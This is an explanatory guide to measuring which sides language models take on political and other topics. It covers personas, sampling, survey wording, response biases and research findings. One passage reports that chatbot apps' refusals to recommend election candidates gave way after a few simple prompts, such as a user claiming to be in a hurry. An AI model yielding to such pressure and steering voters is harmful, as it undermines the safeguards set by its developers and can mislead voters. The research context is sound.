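# How to profile the stated positions of language models across personas and conversations

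## What it means to profile a model's stated positions

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. People talk to these models through chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They ask about topics such as taxes, immigration and religion, and the replies sometimes take a side. Profiling a model's stated positions means measuring which sides its text takes, on which topics, and how much that depends on who asks and how.

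A stated position is the attitude that a model's text expresses towards a topic, whether or not the model actually holds it. A topic is anything people could take sides on. The attitude is the direction of the answer, such as support, opposition, balance or a refusal to take a side, and its strength where a study records it. Much of the research grew out of politics. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) cites the worry that a politically biased model with millions of users could subtly influence society. Models' statements about themselves have also drawn attention, because, as *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) points out, safety evaluations and debates about AI welfare already use them.

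### One question, four answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stands on compulsory voting and asks the model about it in four separate conversations. The answers in this table are invented.

| How the question reaches the model | Invented answer | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly, with nothing before it | Weighs higher turnout against the freedom to abstain and leaves the matter open | Balance |
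| As a multiple-choice item with four degrees of agreement and an order to pick one | "Agree" | Support |
| After an instruction to write as a libertarian columnist | Calls compulsory voting an abuse of state power | Strong opposition |
| After the user has complained that non-voters let the country down | Grants the user's point and says a legal duty could strengthen democracy | Support |

A researcher who ran only the multiple-choice version would report that the model favours compulsory voting, while one who ran only the columnist version would report the opposite, and both would have recorded the model's answer correctly. The two supportive answers also have different causes. The multiple-choice item had no neutral option, so the model could not give an even-handed reply, and in the last conversation the user had already leaned one way.

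Real models' answers vary about as much. Röttger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic and a social axis. They presented the propositions first as multiple-choice items and then as requests for free writing with a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice form and mostly disagreed in the free one. For the other two rows of the table, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* that most of 13 models moved towards an opinion voiced by the user, though one, Kimi K2.5, moved away from it. They also found that assigning political characters to five of the models changed their starting stance.

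GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are long out of date, but newer models are also inconsistent. In the summer of 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six current models to write Swedish texts on 107 policy propositions, with 77 writing tasks for each, such as speeches, policy briefs and letters. One proposition was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. When not told which side to argue, xAI's Grok 4.3 produced 11 texts that gave only the case in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against, 20 only against, and 3 refusals. The texts average −0.46 on a scale from −2 to +2, a mild opposition that describes few of them. Another model labelled the texts, and the planned check by two human coders was not yet complete, so the exact counts may change, but a great many labels would have to be wrong for the texts to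 express a consistent view.

A profile is the distribution of a model's stated positions on each topic over many answers. It gives the shares of answers that are supportive, opposed, balanced or refusals, and shows how those shares vary with the speaker and the context.

### Where the variation comes from

Chance is one source of variation in a model's answers. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called sampling, can produce different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A token with probability p at temperature 1 has, at temperature T, a probability proportional to p^(1/T). For example, if a one-word answer is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability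 0.4 at temperature 1, the probability of "No" falls to about 0.3 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so the answer is never "No".

A researcher who sets the temperature to zero therefore gets a repeatable answer but cannot see how narrow the majority was. One who leaves it at 1 and asks once has a 40 percent chance of recording the minority answer, and even three runs will all return "Yes" about one time in five. Early studies were careless about this. Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve that had used the Political Compass Test on language models. Eight did not report their settings, and six of those had very likely asked each question once at a temperature above zero. By contrast, *Persona Perspectives* (2026), a study of controversial statements, drew ten free-text answers to each statement at a temperature of 0.5. Bruinsma and colleagues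 set the temperature to zero and ran each prompt once, so the spread in Grok's answers comes mainly from the writing tasks.

The system prompt is a block of instructions that a company or researcher places before the conversation, and a product's users usually never see it. In the one that Fu and colleagues print, they tell the model that it is a helpful assistant, ask for an opinion on a news article in at most 200 words, and describe the user as belonging to an older, Republican-aligned group. In another part of the same experiment, they used the system prompt to give the political character to the model itself. An assigned persona, a character that the model is instructed to adopt, changes who is speaking, whereas a description of the user changes only the model's audience. Because a system prompt can contain both, a study needs to keep its exact text.

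Chat software also sends the model all the previous turns with each new message, so if a researcher asks about compulsory voting and then about the voting age, the first answer can influence the second. A fresh conversation, one with no earlier turns, removes this influence, which is why Plisiecki and colleagues gave every questionnaire item its own conversation. Some products store facts about their users and carry them over into new conversations, so a researcher using one has to switch that feature off first. One run of an item, or of a whole questionnaire, in a fresh conversation is called an administration.

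After its first and longest stage of training, a model is known as a base model. It continues whatever text it receives and has no settled manner of its own. In post-training, developers train it further on sample dialogues and on ratings of its replies until it answers like a helpful assistant. The resulting character, which the model uses unless someone assigns another, is the default assistant. Röttger and colleagues argue that post-training makes it meaningful, at least in principle, to look for a model's own positions, because developers specify defaults at that stage. Post-training also has a large effect on how models describe themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 pairs of base and post-trained versions of the same model and found that post-training raised agreement with statements of warmth, absorption and meaning in 62 of them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that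 deliberate prompting and some kinds of ordinary conversation can move a model away from the default. People still disagree about what kind of speaker the assistant is, but one can record its answers without settling that question.

### Asking and coding

The methods for doing so come from two older practices, surveys and content analysis. A survey asks respondents fixed questions and records the answers in a form that allows comparison. If a question is closed, respondents sort their own answers by choosing one of the listed options. A content analysis starts from texts, such as editorials or speeches, and a coder sorts them. The coder is a person or a model that applies a codebook, which is a set of written rules for what counts as support, opposition or neither.

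Profiling usually requires researchers to ask the model questions, as in a survey, and then classify several paragraphs of free text. Multiple-choice questions remove the need for classification, but they force answers into options that may not fit. Free text avoids that problem, though coders can make mistakes when they classify it.

Percentages also mean something different here than they do in an opinion poll. If one model's answers split 60–40 over a thousand responses, the split measures how much that model varies across the prompts the researcher happened to choose, not disagreement among a thousand people. Bruinsma and colleagues picked their 77 tasks by judgement and warn that the set does not estimate how often Swedish voters use each one. So Grok's 11 wholly supportive texts out of 77 do not mean that one Swedish user in seven would receive such a text.

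### Four aims

Researchers ask models opinion questions for several purposes. Because the same questionnaire can serve any of them, readers easily misapply a result obtained for one purpose to another.

A profile of the default assistant describes what a model's text says when no one has assigned it a character and the user has disclosed no view. The Swedish study used neutrally framed prompts to measure this. It also included prompts that told the models which side to take, and they complied on average in 83 to 93 percent of cases when asked for support and in 97 to 99 percent when asked for opposition. Those figures measure how well the models follow an instruction, and including them in the default profile would make the models appear to both support and oppose nearly everything.

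Mapping the range means finding out which positions a model can be led to state. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, borrow the Overton window from political theory, where it means the range of views a society accepts in public debate at a given time. They had 27 models write short essays on the Political Compass propositions, both without a role and in eight extreme political roles, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate the essays. Without a role, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both landed close to the centre, but GPT-4's window covered 45 percent of the possible positions and DeepSeek-V2's under 6 percent. A small window is harder to interpret than a large one, because it can result from a model either declining the extreme roles or playing them badly.

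Profiling a model's stated positions differs from simulating human respondents, where the researcher uses the model as a stand-in to learn what people would answer. For example, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) includes a set of instructions telling the model to respond as an average human being and not as an AI. Profiling also differs from using a model's answers to predict what it will do. Early evidence suggests that the answers predict behaviour poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found an average correlation of only .09 between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour.

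Profiling, as the word is used here, covers a model's default position and its range of positions. Simulation studies use questionnaires that look identical, but they test what a model has absorbed about people by comparing its answers with those that real people gave. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), for example, compared 37 models with real Lithuanian employees and found that the best model did about as well as a statistical baseline with no language model in it. There is no comparable set of correct answers for the default assistant's position on compulsory voting, and even a perfect imitation of socialist and conservative voters would not show what the model writes when it is asked as itself.

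Plisiecki and colleagues measured this gap by giving 41 models the same statements about distress and similar states under two instructions, to answer as themselves and to answer as a typical human. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least inclined to claim such states scored .19 as themselves and .47 as a simulated human. The quarter most inclined to claim them scored .54 and .58. The two groups were therefore .35 apart when answering as themselves but only .11 apart when imitating people. Part of that contrast arises because the models were sorted by their first-person answers, but the sorting is unlikely to fully explain the jump from .19 to .47. A researcher who had only the simulated answers would have thought the models much more alike than they are.

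### Reliability, validity and the order of work

Researchers judge measurements using two terms from psychological testing, reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent measurements give the same result. Validity is how well a measurement captures what its users say it captures.

A model's answer can stay the same when a prompt is repeated but change when the prompt is reworded. Röttger and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at temperature zero, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. The model agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Averages over many items are more stable. The 24-item scales of Plisiecki and colleagues correlated at .84 between versions that shared no text, and at .93 with themselves after eight months.

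A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. In *Persona Perspectives*, the coding rules for moral statements counted practical help with an action as endorsement and a refusal to help as a challenge. The study notes that this is broader than a judgement that the action is acceptable. A coder could apply the rule consistently and still be partly measuring helpfulness. The Swedish study has a similar problem with its prompts. One of its neutral prompts requests an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already leans towards yes. None of the six models produced a majority of opposing texts on any of the 107 propositions, and Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and choice of propositions may be partly responsible.

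Profiling follows a fairly fixed order. The researcher first chooses the speaker and records the speaker setting: the model version, the route of access, the system prompt and any assigned persona. The researcher then asks closed items, open items or both, putting each item to the model more than once and in a fresh conversation each time. Next, the researcher varies the wording, the persona and what the user has said, one at a time where possible, to identify what causes a change in the answer. Coders use the codebook to assign each answer a topic and an attitude, and a second coder independently codes a sample to check how far they agree. The researcher then combines the coded answers into a profile, keeping the different conditions separate and making claims that are, in the phrase of Röttger and colleagues, "local rather than global". Finally, the researcher tests the profile against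 material not used to build it: new wordings, ordinary conversations, or tasks in which the model has to act.

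## Who is speaking when a model states a view

Profiling a language model's views involves choosing which speaker to question, a step that an ordinary opinion poll doesn't need. A poll respondent is one person, who usually had some view before the pollster called, remembers earlier questions, and will be the same person next week. A language model meets none of these conditions. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers used to turn a text into probabilities for the next token. The same weights can produce the answers of a libertarian columnist or a cautious assistant. Unless a product stores notes about its users, nothing from one conversation carries over to the next. Companies also sell models through several products, which can answer the same question differently.

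*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares how a person and a chatbot play twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot starts without one, gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and names an object that fits them all when the user gives up. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. The paper points out that a chatbot could avoid this by writing its choice down in hidden notes. A chatbot's position on compulsory voting could likewise be unsettled until someone asks, or training could have made one answer so much more probable than the rest that it comes out the same every time. The researcher has to ask repeatedly to find out which is true.

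### Five candidates for the speaker

When a researcher writes that "the model supports compulsory voting", "the model" could mean the weights, a product, the default assistant, an assigned persona or a single conversation.

A claim about the weights is the broadest kind. It must hold for everything the weights can produce, in every character and after every opening, so a single instruction to write as a libertarian often produces a counterexample. Comparisons are easier to defend at this level, such as the one Plisiecki and colleagues made between base models and their post-trained versions. Such a comparison does not show what customers read, because customers use the weights only through a product.

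A product consists of a model's weights and whatever the company adds to them, such as a system prompt, safety filters, web search and stored facts about the user. Testing the product shows what its users were likely to read at the time. The result does not extend to another company's product built on the same weights, or to the same product after an update.

Most profiles describe the default assistant. They support statements such as "asked plainly, this version usually declines to take a side on compulsory voting", but not the claim that declining is the model's real opinion and that its attack on state power when playing a columnist is only an act.

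When a model answers as an assigned persona, the finding is about how it portrays that persona. If a model playing a libertarian columnist opposes compulsory voting, that is evidence of how it depicts such columnists, but it reveals little about real columnists or the model's default persona. The model may also play the persona incompletely. *The Assistant Axis* gives an example in which Qwen 3 32B was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, and it replied that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it in China. In a separate part of the study, another model labelled each answer as full role play, partial role play or none. Without a check like this, a study can attribute the assistant's answer to the economist.

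A single conversation is the narrowest candidate for the speaker. Its transcript shows what the text expressed once, after those particular turns. That is enough to support a complaint about a harmful reply, but a poor basis for predicting what the next user will get.

### Role play, quasi-belief and character selection

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several accounts of what the speaker is. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as playing a part. The dialogue opens with text, hidden from the user, that describes a character, typically a helpful assistant, and the model continues with what such a character would plausibly write. They qualify the comparison because a language model, unlike an actor who studies a role in advance, commits to no role. At each point, many characters are compatible with the text so far, each with some probability, and every new turn makes some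 less likely. They call these characters simulacra and call the system that generates them, which includes the model, the sampling procedure and the interface, the simulator.

On this account, a simulacrum can appear to have opinions if the model plays an opinionated character convincingly. The simulator has none, and there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". A stated position is then a fact about the character the model is playing, and a profile describes which characters a set of prompts tends to bring out. But Shanahan and colleagues discuss only the base model and leave open how much post-training changes. Nearly everyone who profiles a model uses a post-trained one.

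David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, is more willing to use the vocabulary of belief, but he adds the prefix "quasi-". His abstract in the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the systems people talk to as "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, traces the prefix to interpretivism, a theory on which someone has a belief if they behave in ways that others can interpret as having it. Chalmers keeps this definition but applies it to a new term, "quasi-belief", so that people can discuss what a model quasi-believes without first settling whether it believes anything. Congdon's example is that Claude seems to quasi-believe in the importance of animal welfare.

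One supportive sentence is enough to express a position, but interpreting a system as quasi-believing something presumably requires a coherent pattern of behaviour that includes its actions as well as its statements. A consistent profile of stated positions would be part of the evidence for such a pattern.

Chalmers also thinks the interlocutor is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. If he is right, a researcher who runs one item in a thousand fresh conversations has talked to a thousand short-lived entities. These entities share the same weights, so they cannot count as a thousand independent respondents.

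According to the character-selection account, which *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) attributes to Marks and colleagues, a base model can produce any of the characters latent in its training data. Post-training selects one of them, the assistant, and the layout of a chat, with its marked turns for user and assistant, brings that character out. On this account, the model does not specially identify with the assistant. G. and Lindsey suspect that this leaves something out. Developers usually train only the assistant's side of a dialogue, and they may select replies for success at a task or for good human ratings, whereas pre-training rewards only accurate prediction. G. and Lindsey argue that with enough of this training, a model could begin to process the assistant's words as its own actions, which they call enaction, as opposed to simulation.

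### Evidence that the default assistant is a reference point

*The Assistant Axis* looked for the default assistant inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and generated 1,200 answers for each by asking 240 questions under each of five versions of the role's instructions. For the default, they asked the same questions with no system prompt and with four neutral ones, such as "Respond as yourself". While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and calculated the directions along which the averages differed most.

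The main direction runs from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, and the roles fall in much the same order in all three models. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the default assistant is 0.03 from the professional end. On the next nine directions, it is at least 0.27 from either extreme. When the researchers shifted activations along the main direction, away from the assistant end, the models more often gave themselves a human name or an invented history.

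So the default has an unusual place among the characters, but post-training may not have created it. The directions were nearly identical when the researchers ran the same texts through Gemma's base version. Pushing base models towards the assistant end made them produce more text in the voices of therapists and consultants. These results fit the idea that post-training picks out a kind of character that was already in the base model. The researchers also conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the default.

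G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are. If the possible tokens have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when two tokens are equally likely. They had five post-trained models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. They then varied the character within one model, Llama 3.1 70B. Its entropy was lower when it read a text as the same character it had written it as, and lowest when that character was the default assistant. The effect was much weaker in the base model.

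They interpret the low entropy as a form of self-recognition. Familiarity could explain at least part of it, because developers train a model more on the assistant's replies than on any other character's. G. and Lindsey list this as one of the likely causes. Under either explanation, post-training has given the default persona a different status from the characters a prompt assigns.

In a follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. G. then showed the model the summaries and asked whether it had written them, with the model answering either in one of these personas or as the plain assistant. When answering as the assistant, the model had a 0.89 probability of claiming the librarian's summaries and a 0.05 probability of claiming the pirate's.

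For personas that differ strongly from the assistant, the best predictor of the answer was a difference between two entropies:

ΔH = H(text read as the assistant) − H(text read as the persona)

The model in the pirate persona, for instance, tended to claim a text as its own if the text was more predictable to the pirate than to the assistant. G. tried 22 substitutes for the assistant in the formula. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the assistant was among the best three of the 23 references, and none of the substitutes did as well overall. For personas that resemble the assistant, such as the professor, the assistant ranked only between 15th and 22nd. The base model was no better as a universal reference, and ranked 11th to 19th for those personas.

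These results are correlations from a single model released in 2024. They concern authorship, and the model was never asked for an opinion. Together with the other two studies, they give researchers a reason to use the default assistant as the baseline for comparing other conditions, but they are far from showing that its answers are the model's true views.

### What remains of the model under a persona

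An assigned persona does not erase the differences between models. When G. and Lindsey told all five of their models to be pirates, each still had the lowest entropy on its own text. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, measured how much of a model shows through in longer exchanges. They built a simulated social network in which five models wrote as 43 characters taken from Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. Then they trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in 145,090 posts and comments. Given a text it had not seen, the classifier identified the right model 92 percent of the time and the right persona 32.6 percent of the time. (They call the model behind a character its "base model", but all five were post-trained chat models.)

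The gap between 92 percent accuracy on models and 33 percent on personas overstates the difference, because personas are harder to guess. Random guessing would find the right model about 20 percent of the time and the right persona about 2.3 percent of the time, so the classifier did between four and five times as well as chance on models and 14 times as well on personas. The personas clearly affected the text, but a different comparison gives better evidence that the model affected it more. Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the texts for each pairing of a model with a persona and looked for the most similar other pairing. In 92 percent of cases, it was the same model with a different persona. More pairings share a model than share a persona, but chance alone would produce a same-model match only about a fifth of the time.

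The classifier relied mostly on style. Typical phrases for GLM-4 were "resonates deeply" and "beautifully captures". For gpt-oss-20b they included "audit trail" and "merkle root", a term from cryptography, so recurring subjects played some part too. None of these phrases expresses an attitude. GLM-4 could write that the case for compulsory voting "resonates deeply", or that the case against it does, and the phrase would point to GLM-4 either way. The finding is therefore compatible with experiments in which a persona reverses a model's stated position. Persona experiments are still worth repeating on several models, because two models playing the same columnist will not write alike and may not argue alike.

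### The same question through an interface and an app

Whether a model states a view can depend on whether it is queried directly or through a consumer product. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes an October 2026 study by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor. The researchers used application programming interfaces (APIs), through which developers connect their own software to a model, and added to each question, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97 percent. The two chose the same candidate in fewer than 10 percent of races. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined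 to answer the same direct question.

OpenAI objected that the prompt had explicitly demanded a recommendation and that "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". The objection is fair about ChatGPT, and nobody should cite the 97 percent as what ChatGPT tells voters. But the result still describes how GPT-6.1 Sol responds when a prompt demands a recommendation, and other companies can build that model into their own products.

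The apps' refusals were also less firm than they looked. Parikh said that simple prompts got around them and produced recommendations much like the earlier ones. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as three New York voters with different politics and tried five apps. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts all except Gemini listed candidates, in most cases once the supposed voter claimed to be in a hurry. Because NPR had asked for candidates who matched the voter's own politics, the lists are little evidence of any leaning in the apps.

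Parikh also reran 30 races with web search switched off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose Democrats in the other three races. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", while Grok's comes from its search terms and sources. A conservative Christian voter guide had appeared in 39 percent of Grok's original answers. The sample is small and the wording had changed, but the Republican lean is clearly a finding about Grok with web search, not about its weights alone. Even without search, the researchers did not control all of Grok's input. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that each API request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

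A model can give similar answers through its API and its app. In another election study, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found many errors in Claude's information about voting. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may not have been active because part of the testing had gone through the API. The nonprofit told NPR that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. That comparison was internal and came from a study of factual accuracy, so it does not show that the API and app would respond alike to a request for an endorsement. Researchers who want to describe an app but can only automate the API should test a sample of their items on both.

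### The speaker-setting record

Researchers should fix the speaker setting before collecting any answers and publish it with the results. They should record the model version, access route, system prompt and persona, as well as the tools, memory and sampling settings, which can change the answers just as much.

| Field | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The full version name and the dates of testing | A product name such as "Grok" covers many versions |
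| Access route | App, API or downloaded weights, and the type of account | Convovo's APIs named candidates where the apps declined |
| Tools and memory | Whether web search and stored user facts were on, and which sources the model retrieved | Grok's Republican lean disappeared without search |
| System prompt | The exact text, or "none", and any hidden text the provider is known to add | Grok's API added about 1,240 unseen tokens |
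| Assigned persona | The exact wording, or "none", and how often the answers stayed in character | Qwen answered as itself when told to be an economist |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, any setting for how long the model reasons, and the number of runs | A single run can record a minority answer |

Running the items without a system prompt is a reasonable way to start profiling the default assistant, but it is only one way to leave the character unassigned. Researchers can follow *The Assistant Axis* and run the items both without a system prompt and with a few neutral ones. If the answers differ, the profile should report them separately. Providers can change a model or its hidden instructions during a study, so it is worth repeating some of the first items at the end.

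## Asking closed survey questions

Closed questions, which have fixed lists of answers, are easy to ask and score, and thousands of people have already answered many of them. But a language model's choice can depend on things unrelated to the topic, such as which option comes last or which one is labeled A. A good procedure therefore measures these influences along with the answers.

### Choosing an instrument and wording the items

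An instrument is a set of items with rules for scoring them. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes two ways to score a model. The first uses the instrument's own key. The Political Compass Test, for example, converts agreement into positions on two axes. The second compares the model's answers with those of a human population, which requires survey data and a measure of the distance between two distributions. One such measure, the Wasserstein distance, multiplies the share of answers that would have to move to make the distributions match by how far they would move. If people split evenly between "agree" and "disagree" on a five-point scale and a model always says "agree", half the answers must move two steps, so the distance is 1.

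Researchers can use a scoring key to place the model on the survey's own axes, or compare its answers with those of other respondents to see whose they resemble. A researcher who only wants the model's position on each topic can report the answers item by item, without either step.

Each item should make one claim that a respondent can accept or reject. It should also include an option for not taking a side, such as "neutral" or "don't know". *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for running questionnaires on language models, can remove the "don't know" option, reverse the order of the options, replace letters with numbers and rephrase the question. Running the same item with and without each change shows which changes affect the answer.

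### Reading the answer

Researchers can read an answer from the model's probabilities or from text it has written. To read option probabilities, they list the options as A, B and so on, end the prompt with "Answer:", and look up how likely the model is to produce each letter next. They then rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1:

share of option i = p(i) / [p(A) + p(B) + …]

This way, a single call gives the whole distribution, whereas sampled answers only estimate it. If a model picks "agree" with probability 0.6, the share of "agree" in ten samples is typically off by about 0.15 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10).

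The rescaling also discards everything else the model might have written. Suppose the next token is "A" with probability 0.12, "B" with 0.06, and "I", as in "I don't take sides on this", with 0.70. Rescaling gives A 67 percent and B 33 percent, although the model would most likely have declined to answer. Providers also tend to reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so an option's letter may be missing.

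*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a closed answer from ten open-weight models. The study presented the options in two orders, with and without letter labels. It measured how far the answers agreed across these versions using Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
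|---|---|---|
| Reading the probabilities of the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Generating text, with only the valid options permitted | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Writing freely, after which the same model classifies the text | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The models were imitating American and German survey respondents, so these figures don't show how stable a default assistant is. They are still a good reason to prefer generated answers where both kinds are available.

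*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested fourteen "decision models", a recent type of model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale and writes no text. These models cannot produce an unreadable answer, but they also cannot refuse, so a model that would have declined still ends up somewhere on the scale. A profile should keep the full distribution, because reducing it to one answer can misrepresent the model. The study's default method takes the average scale point and rounds it. If a model gave probability 0.5 to each end of a five-point scale, the method would record the midpoint, to which the model had given no probability.

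When a model answers in generated text, a program has to match each reply to an option. The word "disagree" contains "agree", so a program that searches for "agree" first will count every disagreement as agreement. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, avoided this by searching for the "disagree" phrases first. They also searched for two-word phrases such as "slightly agree" before single words.

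Replies that match no option need separate codes for refusals to take a side, rejections of the persona, badly formatted answers and technical failures. In one of their two questionnaires, Lopez-Sola and colleagues discarded any reply the program couldn't read and asked again, up to eight times. That is reasonable for formatting errors, but a model that declined seven times in plain prose and answered on the eighth attempt would appear in the data only as having answered. Researchers should save every attempt and report the share of refusals alongside the answers.

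### One item in eight versions

Suppose a researcher asks a model about compulsory voting in three wordings with the same meaning and one with the opposite meaning, and gives the answer options in both orders for each wording. The scale runs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and each number is an average of ten answers, invented for illustration.

| Wording | "Agree" options last | "Agree" options first | Average |
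|---|---|---|---|
| The law should require citizens to vote in national elections | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Voting in national elections should be a legal duty | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Citizens should have to vote in national elections | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reversed: The law should leave citizens free not to vote in national elections | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.10 |

The model agrees that voting should be compulsory, but it also agrees very slightly that voting should not be compulsory. Survey researchers see this pattern in people and call it acquiescence, or agreement bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a standard definition: "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content".

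A simple model treats each score as a sum of three parts. The position counts positively for the first three wordings and negatively for the reversed one. The agreement bias always counts positively. The order bias, here a pull towards later options, counts positively when the "agree" options come last and negatively when they come first. The first three wordings average 0.9 and the reversed one 0.1, which gives:

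position = (0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.4

agreement bias = (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5

Putting the "agree" options last raises the score by 0.6 on average, and the order bias is half of that, 0.3. The top-left cell is then 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2. A researcher who ran only that version would have reported clear support for compulsory voting, even though two-thirds of the score was bias.

The calculation assumes that the reversed wording is an exact opposite. If the word "free" attracted an extra 0.2 of agreement by itself, the estimated position would fall by 0.1 and the estimated agreement bias would rise by the same amount. It is safer to use several reversed wordings than one, and to choose the opposites carefully. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), switching between "allow" and "forbid" had a larger effect on Llama 2 7B than reordering the options did. The calculation also fails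 at the ends of the scale. A model that strongly agreed with all eight versions would get a position of 0 and an agreement bias of 2, but the 0 would not show whether the model is neutral.

Researchers can't replace this work with a standard correction, because the biases differ between models. On the index that study used, agreement bias was slightly positive for Llama 2 7B (1.9) and clearly negative for Llama 2 13B (−11.9), while order effects were 24.9 for the 7B model and 45.8 for the 13B. Both models are old, but if two sizes of the same model can be biased in opposite directions, researchers can't safely apply a correction estimated on one model to another.

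### The early surveys and the letter A

Two collections of poll questions established the basic approach for this research in 2023. OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, compares models' answers to American opinion polls with those of US demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, extends the comparison to surveys from many countries. Both use the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. Other researchers gave models the Political Compass Test or voting-advice questionnaires, and several asked all the questions in one conversation. Many of these studies concluded that models lean left.

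Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, then tested the method itself. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey on matters such as sex, health insurance and recent births. They rearranged the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders where there were too many, and calculated:

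A-bias = (share of "A" answers across all orders) − 1/k

Here k is the number of options. A model that picks "A" 80 percent of the time on two-option questions has an A-bias of 0.3. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It persisted when the option labelled "A" was not listed first, so the letter had an effect separate from its position.

Averaging over the option orders removed these biases and left the base models choosing almost evenly among the options. This undermined the comparisons with human groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the group a model appeared to represent best was the one with the most evenly spread answers, as would be expected if the model answered almost at random.

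The study found the same pattern in the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used. This answers much of the objection that a language model has no sex or health insurance, so guessing evenly among the options is a fair response to a census form. The results were less uniform for post-trained models, whose adjusted answers varied more from question to question. The models are also at least two years old. The study is strong evidence against using a single option order and first-token probabilities, but it doesn't show that today's assistants answer opinion questions at random.

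### A questionnaire that hardly moved

In *AuAu* (2026), Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich gave 17 models 15 questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes, such as deference to leaders and support for harsh punishment. They ran every item ten times and scored the share of answers on the authoritarian side. They concluded that the order of the options made no significant difference to their results. Reversing the options raised the closed-question score by only 0.03 on average, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.13, and the models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93.

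That conclusion is sound for their overall scores because these questionnaires include statements that point in opposite directions, but it doesn't carry over to other instruments. If a model chooses later options too often and the "agree" options come last, it agrees too readily that children should above all learn obedience, which raises its authoritarian score, and also that they should above all learn to question authority, which lowers it. These errors can cancel out in the total even though individual answers change. They don't cancel out in a profile that reports each topic separately, or on a questionnaire whose statements all point the same way.

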